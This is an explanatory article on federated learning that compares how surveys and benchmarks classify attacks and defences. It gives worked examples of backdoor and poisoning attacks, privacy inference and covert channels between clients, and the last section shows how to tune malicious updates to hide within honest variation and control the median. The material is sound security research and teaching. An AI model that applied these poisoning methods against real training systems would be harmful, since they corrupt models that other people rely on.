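# Attacks and defences in federated learning: how they are classified and how to compare them fairly

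## How does federated learning work, and what can an attacker see or change?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners without requiring them to hand that data over. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard procedure with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but private. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google (next-word prediction in the Gboard keyboard), Apple (speech recognition for Siri) and the Chinese bank WeBank (credit-risk prediction)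 among the users of federated learning.

The data stay with the clients, so the server cannot inspect them, and a dishonest client can send an update that corrupts the global model (a poisoning attack). Each update also comes from private data, so someone who reads it may be able to infer something about those data (a privacy attack).

### One training round

Training runs in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. First, the server samples from the available clients; a phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The sampled clients then download the current global model, and each trains it on local data. The server collects the updates and combines them using a formula called the aggregation rule. Finally, it applies the combined update to the global model,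 and a new round starts with a new sample. A typical phone application has between a million and ten billion devices to draw on, uses 50 to 5,000 in each round, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of sampled clients and $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. The client starts from $w_t$, splits its data into batches, and for each batch $b$ takes one step of gradient descent:

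$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. After $E$ passes over its data the client has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages these versions, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

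In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the server averages the clients' parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples. Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1.0, and two clients take part, one with 300 examples and one with 100. Local training moves the parameter to 1.4 on the larger client and to 0.6 on the smaller, so the new global value is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the smaller client reports −4.2 instead, the average is exactly zero, and it could move the average any distance by reporting a more extreme value.

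Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate small datasets. The average of the two models was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss over the full training set than either model alone. This is why all the sampled clients download the same $w_t$ at the start of every round.

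In FedSGD, the simpler procedure, a client does no more than compute one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss over its local data. The server takes the step itself:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, g_k$$

FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which each client makes one pass over its data and treats all of it as a single batch. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps before it reports under FedAvg, but only one under FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It also means that someone reading an update sees the net result of many steps through model parameters known only to the client, rather than a single gradient computed at known parameters.

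Implementations also differ in whether a client sends its whole model or only the change $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which the server then averages and adds to $w_t$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in *SoK*, noticed that some studies that claim to use FedAvg actually use FedOpt, a variant in which the server applies the averaged change with its own learning rate, here set to 1. Under a plain average with the same client weights, the two methods give the same model. They may give different models under a defence that measures the length or direction of what clients send, because a whole model and a small change to it have very different lengths and directions.

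### Who the clients are and what data they hold

All of this describes horizontal federated learning, where clients record the same features about different people, as two hospitals with the same patient form would. In vertical federated learning, clients record different features about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city with overlapping customers. Vertical clients exchange intermediate results of the computation instead of model parameters, so both the training and the opportunities for attack differ. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier surveys for omitting vertical federated learning, and nearly all the experiments that compare attacks and defences still concern the horizontal kind.

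Federated learning systems are also classified by type of client. Cross-device systems run on phones and similar devices, in principle up to ten billion of them. The server uses a tiny fraction of these in each round, and 5% or more of those selected are expected to drop out. A device will probably take part at most once in training a given model. Cross-silo systems connect between two and about a hundred organisations, which are nearly always available and normally take part in every round.

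One corrupt phone among millions has a negligible effect, whereas one corrupt member of a small consortium could, in Avent and colleagues' judgement, have an enormous effect, and it can adjust its attack as training goes on. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, see less danger in cross-silo systems. They found that false training data had no effect there, even under a plain average. They consider direct falsification of the updates unlikely to be a major risk, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. That argument addresses the likelihood of a break-in, but not how much damage a successful one would do.

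Clients also differ in what they hold. Their data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each local dataset looks like a random draw from the whole. Real data seldom do: one person photographs dogs, another food. Researchers who have only a public image collection must therefore make non-IID data artificially, and the usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. In the version of Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, the experimenter draws a set of label shares for each client and then deals out images to match. A parameter α controls the skew. As α grows, every client's shares approach those of the whole dataset; as it nears zero, each client ends up with a single label. With three equally common labels (cat, dog, bird), draws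 might look like this:

| α | Client A: cat / dog / bird | Client B: cat / dog / bird |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35% / 31% / 34% | 32% / 35% / 33% |
| 3 | 62% / 29% / 9% | 15% / 33% / 52% |
| 0.1 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 98% / 0% / 2% |

An α quoted without its formula is ambiguous. Hsu and colleagues divide α among all the labels, so with ten labels and α = 0.5, each label gets a parameter of 0.05. Many other experimenters give each label the full 0.5. Each label makes up 10% of a client's data on average either way, but the standard deviation is about 24 percentage points under the first convention and 12 under the second. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses a third variant, which divides each label's examples among the clients separately, so some clients get more data than others.

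Skew can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass, the accuracy of plain FedAvg fell to around 35% on the most skewed data, against 86% for a model trained centrally. A modified server step that carries over part of the previous updates kept accuracy above 75%. A low score in a poisoning experiment is therefore evidence of a strong attack only if the same system, on the same split, did well without the attack. Skew also makes honest updates differ more from one another, which makes a false update harder to detect.

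### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what that attacker can know and do. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues first divide attackers into outsiders and insiders. An outsider taps the communication channel or queries the finished model. An insider takes part in the training, as a client or as the server, and can do far more, so research concentrates on insiders.

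What an insider knows depends on its role. A client knows the global model, its own trained version and its own dataset. A phone gets the global model only in the rounds it is sampled for, while a bank in a cross-silo system gets it every round. A client can sometimes use this knowledge to learn about the others. If two hospitals train together by plain FedAvg and each knows the averaging weights, either can subtract its own contribution from the new global model and recover the other's exactly. With a thousand participants, the same subtraction gives only the others' combined contribution.

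An attacker at the server knows more than one at a client. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assume it knows the global model after each round, every client's model or gradient, the identity of the participants, the labels each client holds and possibly the size of each client's dataset. Assuming it knows the labels is generous, because FedAvg uses dataset sizes to weight the clients' updates but doesn't require clients to share their labels.

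Production systems increasingly limit what the server can see. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes how systems at Google and elsewhere adopted secure aggregation, a family of techniques that let the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only approved programs, which run in protected server hardware and are open to public inspection, can decrypt the data, and the operator receives the results they release. A dishonest phone could still upload false examples, but it cannot directly falsify the update because it no longer computes it. Benchmarks such as that of Zhang and colleagues test the older arrangement, in which clients send updates.

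Attackers can also be classified by whether they follow the protocol, regardless of their position in the system. A passive attacker, often called honest but curious, follows the protocol and studies whatever it receives. An example is someone who can copy a server's records but cannot install new code on it. An active attacker departs from the protocol. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tie active attacks to the aim of corrupting the model, which is too narrow, since a server can also interfere in order to spy. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers a server that sends different parameters to different clients and learns about their data from the way their updates differ.

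Several clients can also coordinate their updates, or one attacker can run many fake clients. A server can collude with some clients to learn about the others. In poisoning research, though, the attacker is nearly always a client, because whoever controls the server can change the global model directly.

Studies of poisoning differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows about the server and the other clients. By default, Khan and colleagues assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule and the gradients of all the honest clients, though they withhold those gradients in some experiments. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call knowledge of the aggregation rule unrealistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker knows the rule, but consider access to every client's data impractical. A better-informed attacker is a harder test for a defence, but an attack that needs so much information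 may never occur.

The last part is the share of clients the attacker controls. Khan and colleagues use 20%, a common benchmark in earlier work. For large phone systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 0.1% of clients if the attacker only tampers with training data, and about 0.01% if the attacker must break into the device to alter the update itself. Some attack papers assume the attacker controls a quarter of clients, which for Gboard, with roughly a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Sampling widens the gap between these benchmarks and large deployments. If 50 clients all take part in every round and 20% are corrupt, the server receives ten false updates each time. If it instead samples 50 clients per round from a huge population of which 0.1% is corrupt, only about one round in twenty contains a false update.

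### Two ways to score an attack

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. If it labels 8,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, its main-task accuracy is 85%. An attacker who wants the model to fail in general tries to lower this accuracy, and the damage is how far it falls below what the same system reaches without an attack. Experimenters can measure that drop by running the training twice, once with the attack and once without. An operator usually can't, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model has fallen from 85% to around 80% may assume 80% is the best it can get.

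Some attackers try to cause one particular mistake without changing the model's other answers. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose the attacker wants any picture with a small white square in the corner to be labelled "bird". The experimenter adds the square to 1,000 test images that don't show birds. If the model labels 730 of them "bird", the attack success rate is 73%. The test excludes images of birds because a correct answer would otherwise count as a successful attack. Even a model that hasn't been attacked will mistake a few of the images for birds, so its rate is rarely exactly zero.

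Neither main-task accuracy nor attack success rate is much use alone. A model can keep its 85% accuracy on ordinary images while giving the attacker's chosen label to nearly every image with the white square. And a defence that damages the model so badly that it labels every image "cat" reduces the attack success rate to 0%, but main-task accuracy is then only 10% on ten equally common classes.

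## How are the attacks and the defences classified?

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues first divide attacks into those on the model and those on privacy. They then classify each kind separately, because attacks differ too much in aim and method to share one set of classes.

### Attacks on the model

This scheme labels each attack on the model by its timing, its objective, the part it poisons and its frequency.

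Attacks can be classified by whether they take place at training time, which runs from the collection of the data to the last round, or at inference time, when people use the finished model to make predictions. The term "inference attack" has a different meaning. It refers to an attack that deduces private information, often during training.

The attacker's objective is either to lower the model's accuracy in general (an untargeted attack) or to add a hidden second task to the model (a backdoor attack). Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues illustrate backdoors with a face-recognition lock. The attacker may want the lock to admit five particular people who have no right of entry (an "input-instance-key" strategy) or anybody who wears a polka-dot bow (a "pattern-key" strategy). They subdivide backdoors by how the attacker adds the pattern (blended over the whole image, placed on one region like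 an accessory, or both), whether all attacking clients plant the same pattern, and whether the pattern changes over time.

An attacker can poison either the client's training data or its update. To poison the data, the attacker can change labels, alter examples, or add examples from outside the normal range, such as pictures from another field or pure noise. To poison the update, the attacker can fill it with random numbers or compute values that do the most damage while looking ordinary.

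Attacks can also be classified by frequency, according to whether they take place in one round or several. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call a repeated attack "multiple or adaptive". This can be confusing, because Khan and colleagues and many others use "adaptive" for an attack tailored to the defence it faces. An attack can have either property without the other.

Suppose a bank shuffles the labels of its loan records before every round. This is an untargeted, repeated data-poisoning attack at training time. If the bank instead swaps two particular labels, the attack becomes targeted, but the rest of its classification stays the same. Classifying an attack by its objective, its frequency, what it poisons and when it happens is therefore more informative than using a single name, particularly when two papers use the same name for attacks that need different access to the client.

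Data poisoning and update poisoning overlap. False data also produce a false update, and an attacker who can rewrite the update can imitate anything that false data would have done. Many attackers train on false data and then multiply the resulting update by a large factor, so that it survives averaging with the honest ones. This step is called boosting. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues boost the updates that come from flipped labels in their experiments, yet they report the results as data poisoning. An attacker who can only tamper with a phone's photographs could not boost an update. The results of Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues therefore do not contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that false training data alone did no harm in cross-silo systems, because the two groups used the same name for attacks of very different strength.

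### Attacks on privacy

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues sort privacy attacks by what the attacker infers. Suppose several hospitals train a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In a feature inference attack, the attacker recovers training data, such as a patient's X-ray. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has an X-ray and finds out whether a hospital trained on it. In a property inference attack, the attacker learns something general that the model was never meant to predict, such as the share of one hospital's patients who have a pacemaker.

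Feature inference attacks can be divided further by whether clients send gradients, as in FedSGD, or model parameters, as in FedAvg. An attack written for one kind of update may not work on the other. Property inference attacks can be divided by whether the property belongs to one client or to the whole population of clients. Feature inference in horizontal federated learning is often called reconstruction, and property inference is also called attribute inference.

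The classes overlap. Someone who reconstructs an X-ray from a hospital's update also learns that the hospital trained on it. Some attackers first generate imitations of the clients' data, then use them to improve a membership attack. Sorting attacks by what the attacker finally learns is still useful because it helps a hospital see what kind of disclosure to expect.

### Defences by location

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues sort defences by where they run, and note for each which attacks it can counter. They decided against sorting by attack because one defence may work against several kinds. Differential privacy, for example, limits each client's contribution and adds noise, which limits what an update reveals about the client and can also weaken a backdoor. A list arranged by attack would have to repeat it under several headings.

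| Where it runs | Subgroup | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Robust aggregation | Replaces the plain average with a rule that extreme updates move less |
| Server | Anomaly detection | Looks for suspicious updates and leaves them out |
| Server | Differential privacy | Limits the size of each update and adds noise when combining them |
| Server | Modified learning rate | Reverses the step for parameters on which too few clients agree about the direction |
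| Server | "Less is more" | Chiefly prunes redundant neurons from the finished model |
| Client | Differential privacy | Adds noise before anything leaves the client |
| Client | Perturbation | Distorts or drops revealing parts of the data or update, without a formal guarantee |
| Client | Optimised training | Changes honest clients' local training to counteract poisoning |
| Communication channel | Secure multi-party computation | Lets the parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs |
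| Communication channel | Blockchain | Spreads coordination over many machines to avoid a single point of failure |

The location of a defence also shows whom the participants have to trust. A server defence is useless against a dishonest server, which can switch it off. A client defence protects clients even if the server is dishonest, but only those that run it. A defence in the communication channel hides individual updates from the server, but the combined result remains visible and may still leak information.

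Some defences fit more than one location or subgroup. Differential privacy appears twice in the table, since either the server or the client can add the noise. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues count a defence as robust aggregation if the server limits every update to a maximum length and averages the results, but as a defence based on differential privacy if the server also adds a little noise, even where the noise is too weak to guarantee any privacy. They acknowledge that some defences combine features of two categories, and put each in the one they think represents it best.

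However, defences that run in the same place can work differently. The server can take the median of the updates or prune the finished model, but it computes the median in every round and prunes only once, after training. An engineer who wants to combine two defences needs to know when each one runs.

### Sorting by intervention, by processing and by harm

Zhang and colleagues leave privacy aside in their FLPoison benchmark. They sort attacks by whether the attacker intervenes in the data, in the model's training and update, or in both, which they call a hybrid attack. They divide model poisoning further by stage. At the training stage, the attacker changes settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. At the post-training stage, the attacker alters the result of local training, using only what the client knows. At the update stage, the attacker uses information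 about other clients' updates, obtained by eavesdropping or from accomplices.

These stages all fall within a single round, so "post-training" here means after one client's local training. In Khan and colleagues' classification of defences, it means after the last round. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues would count all of Zhang and colleagues' stages as training time.

This arrangement suits an experimenter because it shows which part of a client's program the attack replaces and what the attacker has to know. The benchmark contains eight model-poisoning attacks, two data-poisoning attacks and five hybrids. Two of the model-poisoning attacks need no information from other clients, and the other six belong to the update stage. The training stage has no separate examples because attackers usually combine changed settings with false data, which makes the attack a hybrid.

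Zhang and colleagues deliberately do not make the attacker's objective a main division. But all eight model-poisoning attacks they selected are untargeted, while the seven data-poisoning and hybrid attacks aim at particular wrong answers. So if a defence does well against the eight and badly against the seven, the reason could be either the point of intervention or the objective. Separating the two would require tests with untargeted data poisoning and with backdoors planted purely by altering the update. The four labels of Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues make such missing combinations easy to spot.

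Zhang and colleagues divide defences into two broad classes. Robust aggregation produces a reliable result even when some of the updates are false, and outlier detection identifies abnormal updates and removes them. These correspond roughly to two of the five server subgroups in the table above. The two classes are hard to separate. Krum counts as robust aggregation, but it keeps only the update closest to its neighbours and so removes more updates than most detectors do. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from the previous round's result rather than removing them, yet Zhang and colleagues mention it among the outlier detectors.

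Khan and colleagues classify only defences, along three dimensions. One is how the defence processes the clients' updates. It may filter them by dropping whole updates or individual values, reweight them so that doubtful ones count for less, or modify them, for example by shortening those above a certain length.

Defences also differ in the information the server needs. Only some need a small dataset at the server. Most need access to every client's full update, but a few work with a reduced version, such as the client's predictions on a set of examples.

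The remaining dimension is the phase in which a method acts. This can be during clients' local training, before or after the server combines their updates, or once all training is over. *FedRecover*, for instance, works only after training. It reconstructs a clean model from stored copies of earlier models and updates, once another method has identified the malicious clients.

A practitioner can use these dimensions to rule out defences. A company that holds no suitable data cannot use a defence that needs a dataset at the server. If its system uses secure aggregation, a defence that inspects each client's update cannot run in its usual form. The phases also show which defences might work together, since one that acts before aggregation need not interfere with one that acts after training. Khan and colleagues used the scheme to pick three dissimilar defences for their tests and to find neglected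 types. Most of the defences they classified run on the server before aggregation, and *FedRecover* was the only one that repaired a model after training by estimating clean updates.

An older convention in computer security sorts threats by which property they violate: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system gives correct results) or availability (the system works when people need it). *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) applies this convention to both attacks and defences. Privacy attacks violate confidentiality. Poisoning can violate integrity, by producing wrong answers, or availability, by making the model so bad or so slow to train that nobody can use it. A hospital's security staff can fit these headings into the risk assessment they already make for other systems. However, the headings contain little technical detail,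 and one poisoning attack may fall under two of them.

A systematic review from the University of Huddersfield, *Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), covers research published between 2023 and 2025. It sorts attacks by objective and method, and defences into robust aggregation, privacy-preserving techniques, anomaly detection and adversarial training. It also links attack goals, target layers and defence mechanisms in a single framework, which makes it easier to find a defence against a known threat. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues need a separate table for this, to match their two classifications. However, a defence with several uses has to appear in several places in the review's framework, and sorting by location avoids this repetition.

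### One attack and one defence in several schemes

In the distributed backdoor attack, several clients divide a visual pattern among themselves, and each trains on images that show only its own piece. The attacker later triggers the wrong answer by giving the finished model an image with the whole pattern. FLTrust is a defence in which the server computes an update from a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies FLTrust and other defences by whether they protect the model's performance, its fairness, or both.

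| Example | Scheme | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed backdoor attack | Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues | Backdoor attack with several patterns, or several parts of one pattern |
| Distributed backdoor attack | Zhang and colleagues | Hybrid: false data plus enlarged updates |
| Distributed backdoor attack | Abad and colleagues | Backdoor; counts as model poisoning if the attackers enlarge their updates, otherwise as data poisoning |
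| FLTrust | Zhang and colleagues | Outlier detection, with the narrower label "learning-based" |
| FLTrust | Khan and colleagues | Re-weighing by similarity; small dataset at the server |
| FLTrust | Li and colleagues | "Evaluation-based robust aggregation"; protects performance, not fairness |

The entries for the distributed backdoor attack are compatible because they describe different aspects of it. The entries for FLTrust conflict, at least in their wording, because one group classifies it as outlier detection and another as robust aggregation. Both descriptions have some basis, since FLTrust removes any update that points away from the server's own by giving it a weight of zero, then combines the rest in a weighted average.

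Like FLTrust, Auror is classified in different ways. This early defence groups clients by certain informative parameters in their updates and keeps the larger group. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call it anomaly detection, Zhang and colleagues call it similarity-based, and Khan and colleagues list it among the defences that condense updates. Readers therefore need to know which defences a writer counts as robust aggregation to interpret a claim such as "robust aggregation fails on non-IID data".

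### "Targeted" and "backdoor"

Papers also differ in how they use "targeted" and "backdoor", two of the most common words for attacks. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues write "targeted or backdoor attacks" as if the terms meant the same thing. Khan and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that lowers accuracy on specific inputs, and a backdoor as a targeted attack in which those inputs carry a trigger, such as a sticker or a pattern of pixels. Zhang and colleagues introduce backdoors as a subtype of data poisoning, although most of the backdoor attacks in their benchmark are hybrids.

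Papers define backdoors differently. An attack that makes the model read every handwritten 1 as a 7 is clearly targeted, but it has no trigger, so Khan and colleagues would not call it a backdoor. It also fits Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' definition badly, because they consider a backdoor successful only if the model still does well on its original task. If the ten digits are equally common, this attack lowers main-task accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

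In another example, the attacker wants green cars with white stripes to be labelled as birds. Abad and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor. The attacker changes the labels but adds nothing to the pictures, so people can disagree about whether the stripes count as a trigger. Everyone agrees that it is a backdoor if the attacker adds a white square to any picture they want labelled "bird".

The terms differ because they describe different aspects of an attack: whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, whether the affected inputs carry a mark, whether the model must keep working normally on other inputs, and how the attacker gets the behaviour into the model. The clearest usage keeps "targeted" as the wider term and reserves "backdoor" for attacks that leave performance on ordinary inputs intact, with or without an added mark. This distinction matters in practice because an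 ordinary accuracy test can reveal the misread 1s but will probably miss the striped cars. A defence tested only on swapped digits has not been shown to stop backdoors, even if its designers report success against "targeted attacks".

### Free riders

Some federated systems reward clients for taking part, with payment or with access to the finished model. A free rider collects the reward without doing the work. It may send random numbers, or return something close to the global model it just received. A client may free-ride out of laziness, or because it lacks data or has a slow computer. It gains nothing if the model gets worse.

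Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues nevertheless classify free riders as untargeted attackers, because random updates have the same effect whatever the sender's motive. Abad and colleagues put them in a separate class under availability. The first classification is enough if the only goal is to protect the model, since the server can treat random updates from a saboteur and a free rider alike. The operator of a reward scheme has to distinguish the two, because a free rider takes money from the other participants even when its updates do no damage.

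A free rider that returns the global model unchanged slows training without pulling it in a wrong direction. If nine honest clients have 100 examples each and a free rider also reports 100, FedAvg gives the free rider a tenth of the weight, and the global model moves 90% as far in that round as it would have without it. If the free rider claims 900 examples, it gets half the weight and the model moves half as far. Abad and colleagues describe free riders who train on a small dataset and claim a large one, and others who enlarge their updates to get a bigger share of the reward. These free riders differ little from clients that poison the model deliberately.

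In what Zhang and colleagues call the mimic attack, the attacker copies an honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight and the other clients' data too little. A lazy client that managed to copy another client's update would have the same effect. The two differ only in purpose, which the server cannot observe.

### Poisoning in the service of spying

An attacker may also corrupt the model to learn about the data. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues cite an attack by Chase and others in which the attacker alters part of the training data so that the finished model reveals a property of the rest. They class it as property inference because that is its final purpose. They also describe an attack by Hitaj and others in which a malicious client generates imitations of another client's data and mislabels them. The victim then has to train harder to tell the classes apart,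 so its updates reveal more about its data.

Classifying attacks by purpose separates the two main branches, but it can hide part of the harm an attack does. When Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues ran a membership inference attack from the server, one version undid some of the model's learning on the examples being tested, to see whether the client would restore it. On handwritten digits, main-task accuracy was 99% without this step and 10% with it, which is no better than guessing. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken this privacy attack for an attempt to damage the model.

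An attacker can also use spying to prepare for poisoning. In one attack, which the same survey lists under data poisoning, a client behaves honestly while it learns to imitate the other clients' data, then uses the imitations to build false training examples. A defence that kept the client from learning about the others would also weaken the poisoning.

Covert channels fit neither branch. In this attack, several clients pass messages to one another through the global model by altering small parts of its parameters in a way they agreed on beforehand. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues classify this as model poisoning because the clients falsify their updates. But the clients are not trying to lower the model's accuracy, make it give a chosen wrong answer, or learn about anyone's data. The attack can therefore be classified by its moment, the part it poisons and its frequency, but no existing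 label suits its objective.

### Attacks on the finished model

After training, an attacker can still cause mistakes by changing the input. In an evasion attack, the attacker adds a small, carefully computed disturbance to a picture so that the model misclassifies it. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues include such attacks through their "moment" criterion, but most of the rest of their scheme doesn't apply to them, because an evasion attacker poisons no part of the training and leaves the model unchanged. Evasion fits more easily into the scheme of Abad and colleagues, who count a wrong answer as a failure of integrity whether the attacker tampered with the model or with the picture. Zhang and colleagues and Khan and colleagues cover only poisoning, which excludes evasion.

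Federated learning can make evasion easier, because a client receives the whole model and can calculate directly how to alter a picture to fool it. An attacker on an ordinary online service may only be able to submit pictures and see the answers. Model extraction, in which an attacker builds a copy of a model by querying it, interests only outsiders, because clients already have a copy.

Attackers plant backdoors during training and use them afterwards. Surveys classify backdoors as training-time attacks because the model changes during training, which is also the only time a rule for combining updates can counter them.

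### Attacks on fairness

The most recent case that is hard to classify involves models that treat groups of people differently. Li and colleagues describe attackers who train on data in which they have flipped a sensitive attribute, such as recording women as men and men as women. Their "dual-facet" attack also adds random noise to the updates to damage both accuracy and fairness.

They measure fairness in two ways. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the shares of the two groups that get a favourable prediction, such as approval of a loan. The absolute statistical parity difference (ASPD) is the gap between these shares:

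$$\text{ASPD} = |p_0 - p_1|$$

The absolute equal opportunity difference (AEOD) leaves out everyone who doesn't actually qualify. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the shares of qualified people in each group who get a favourable prediction, then

$$\text{AEOD} = |q_0 - q_1|$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and half of each group qualify. One model approves 45 of the 50 qualified applicants and 5 of the 50 unqualified ones in each group. It makes ten mistakes per group, so its accuracy is 90%, and both measures are zero. Another model approves all 50 qualified men and 10 unqualified men, but only 40 qualified women and no unqualified ones. It also makes ten mistakes per group, so its accuracy is also 90%. But it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so the first measure is 0.2. The second is also 0.2, because the model approves every qualified man but only 80% of the qualified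 women.

Neither main-task accuracy nor the attack success rate would reflect the change from one model to the other. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' two objectives don't describe it either, because the attacker has not lowered accuracy in general or taught the model a chosen answer for a particular person or pattern. For this reason, Li and colleagues list performance and fairness as separate targets, and attackers may pursue either or both. The other labels still apply, since flipping the attribute is data poisoning at training time.

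The classification of the dual-facet attack can depend on whether one classifies each client or the whole group. In the synchronous version, every malicious client flips the attribute and adds noise to its update, so each is a hybrid attacker in Zhang and colleagues' terms. In the split version, some clients only flip the attribute and others only add noise. Each client then carries out a pure data-poisoning or model-poisoning attack, and only the group is hybrid. A defence that judges clients one at a time needs a test for each of the two kinds of false update in the split version.

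## How do attacks corrupt the shared model?

The server changes the global model only by combining updates, so every poisoning attack must work through the updates malicious clients send. A single extreme update is enough to shift a plain average. Against a robust aggregation rule, the attacker needs a harmful update that looks enough like an honest one to affect the result.

In most of the worked examples here, 50 clients, ten of them malicious, have equal amounts of data and take part in every round. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of clients, $m$ is the number of malicious clients, and $\bar g$ is the average of the honest clients' updates.

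### Crude attacks

An attacker who flips labels follows the normal training procedure but uses false labels. Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, replace each label $l$ with $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes and labels are numbered from zero. With ten handwritten digits, a 0 becomes a 9 and a 3 becomes a 6. The attacker needs only its own data, and the main trace is a local model that does badly on correctly labelled examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, suggest why label flipping did little harm to the median, a rule that takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The false values probably fall on both sides of the honest ones, so they don't push the middle value in a consistent direction.

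In the Gaussian attack, as Zhang and colleagues define it, each malicious client sends random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The attacker needs no data or knowledge to do this. The random updates do most harm late in training, when honest updates have become small, but their length makes them obvious. An update with $d$ entries and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for a model with a million parameters and $\sigma = 0.1$.

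Fang and colleagues use the name "Gaussian attack" for a much weaker attack. For each parameter, the attacker fits a normal distribution to all the clients' honest values and draws the false values from it. This requires seeing every honest client's model, yet the false values centre on the honest average. Fang and colleagues included the attack to show that random updates do little against robust rules. A defence that withstands it may still fail against large random noise.

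Sign flipping is more purposeful. The malicious client computes its honest gradient $g$ and sends $-\lambda g$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number. If all the clients' gradients are about equal, the plain average becomes

$$\frac{(n-m)\,g - m\lambda g}{n} = \frac{40 - 10\lambda}{50}\,g$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model still moves in the right direction, at 60% of its normal speed. It stops at $\lambda = 4$ and moves backwards at larger values. The attacker needs only its own gradient, but the false updates point the opposite way from most other updates and, at large $\lambda$, are much longer.

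### Hiding inside the honest spread

Honest clients' updates vary, and the attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) hides malicious updates within that variation. For each parameter $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values. All the malicious clients then send the same slightly shifted value, $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ or $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$.

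The attacker chooses $z$ so that the false value becomes the median. Suppose it shifts a parameter upwards. A majority of 50 clients is 26, and the attacker controls ten, so it needs another 16 honest clients whose values lie even higher:

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m = 26 - 10 = 16$$

The other 24 of the 40 honest clients have to lie below the false value. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the largest usable shift is

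$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m} \right\}, \qquad \frac{n-m-s}{n-m} = \frac{24}{40} = 0.6$$

This gives a $z$ of about 0.25. In sorted order, the 50 values are then 24 honest ones, ten identical false ones and 16 more honest ones. The median is the average of the 25th and 26th values, which are both false.

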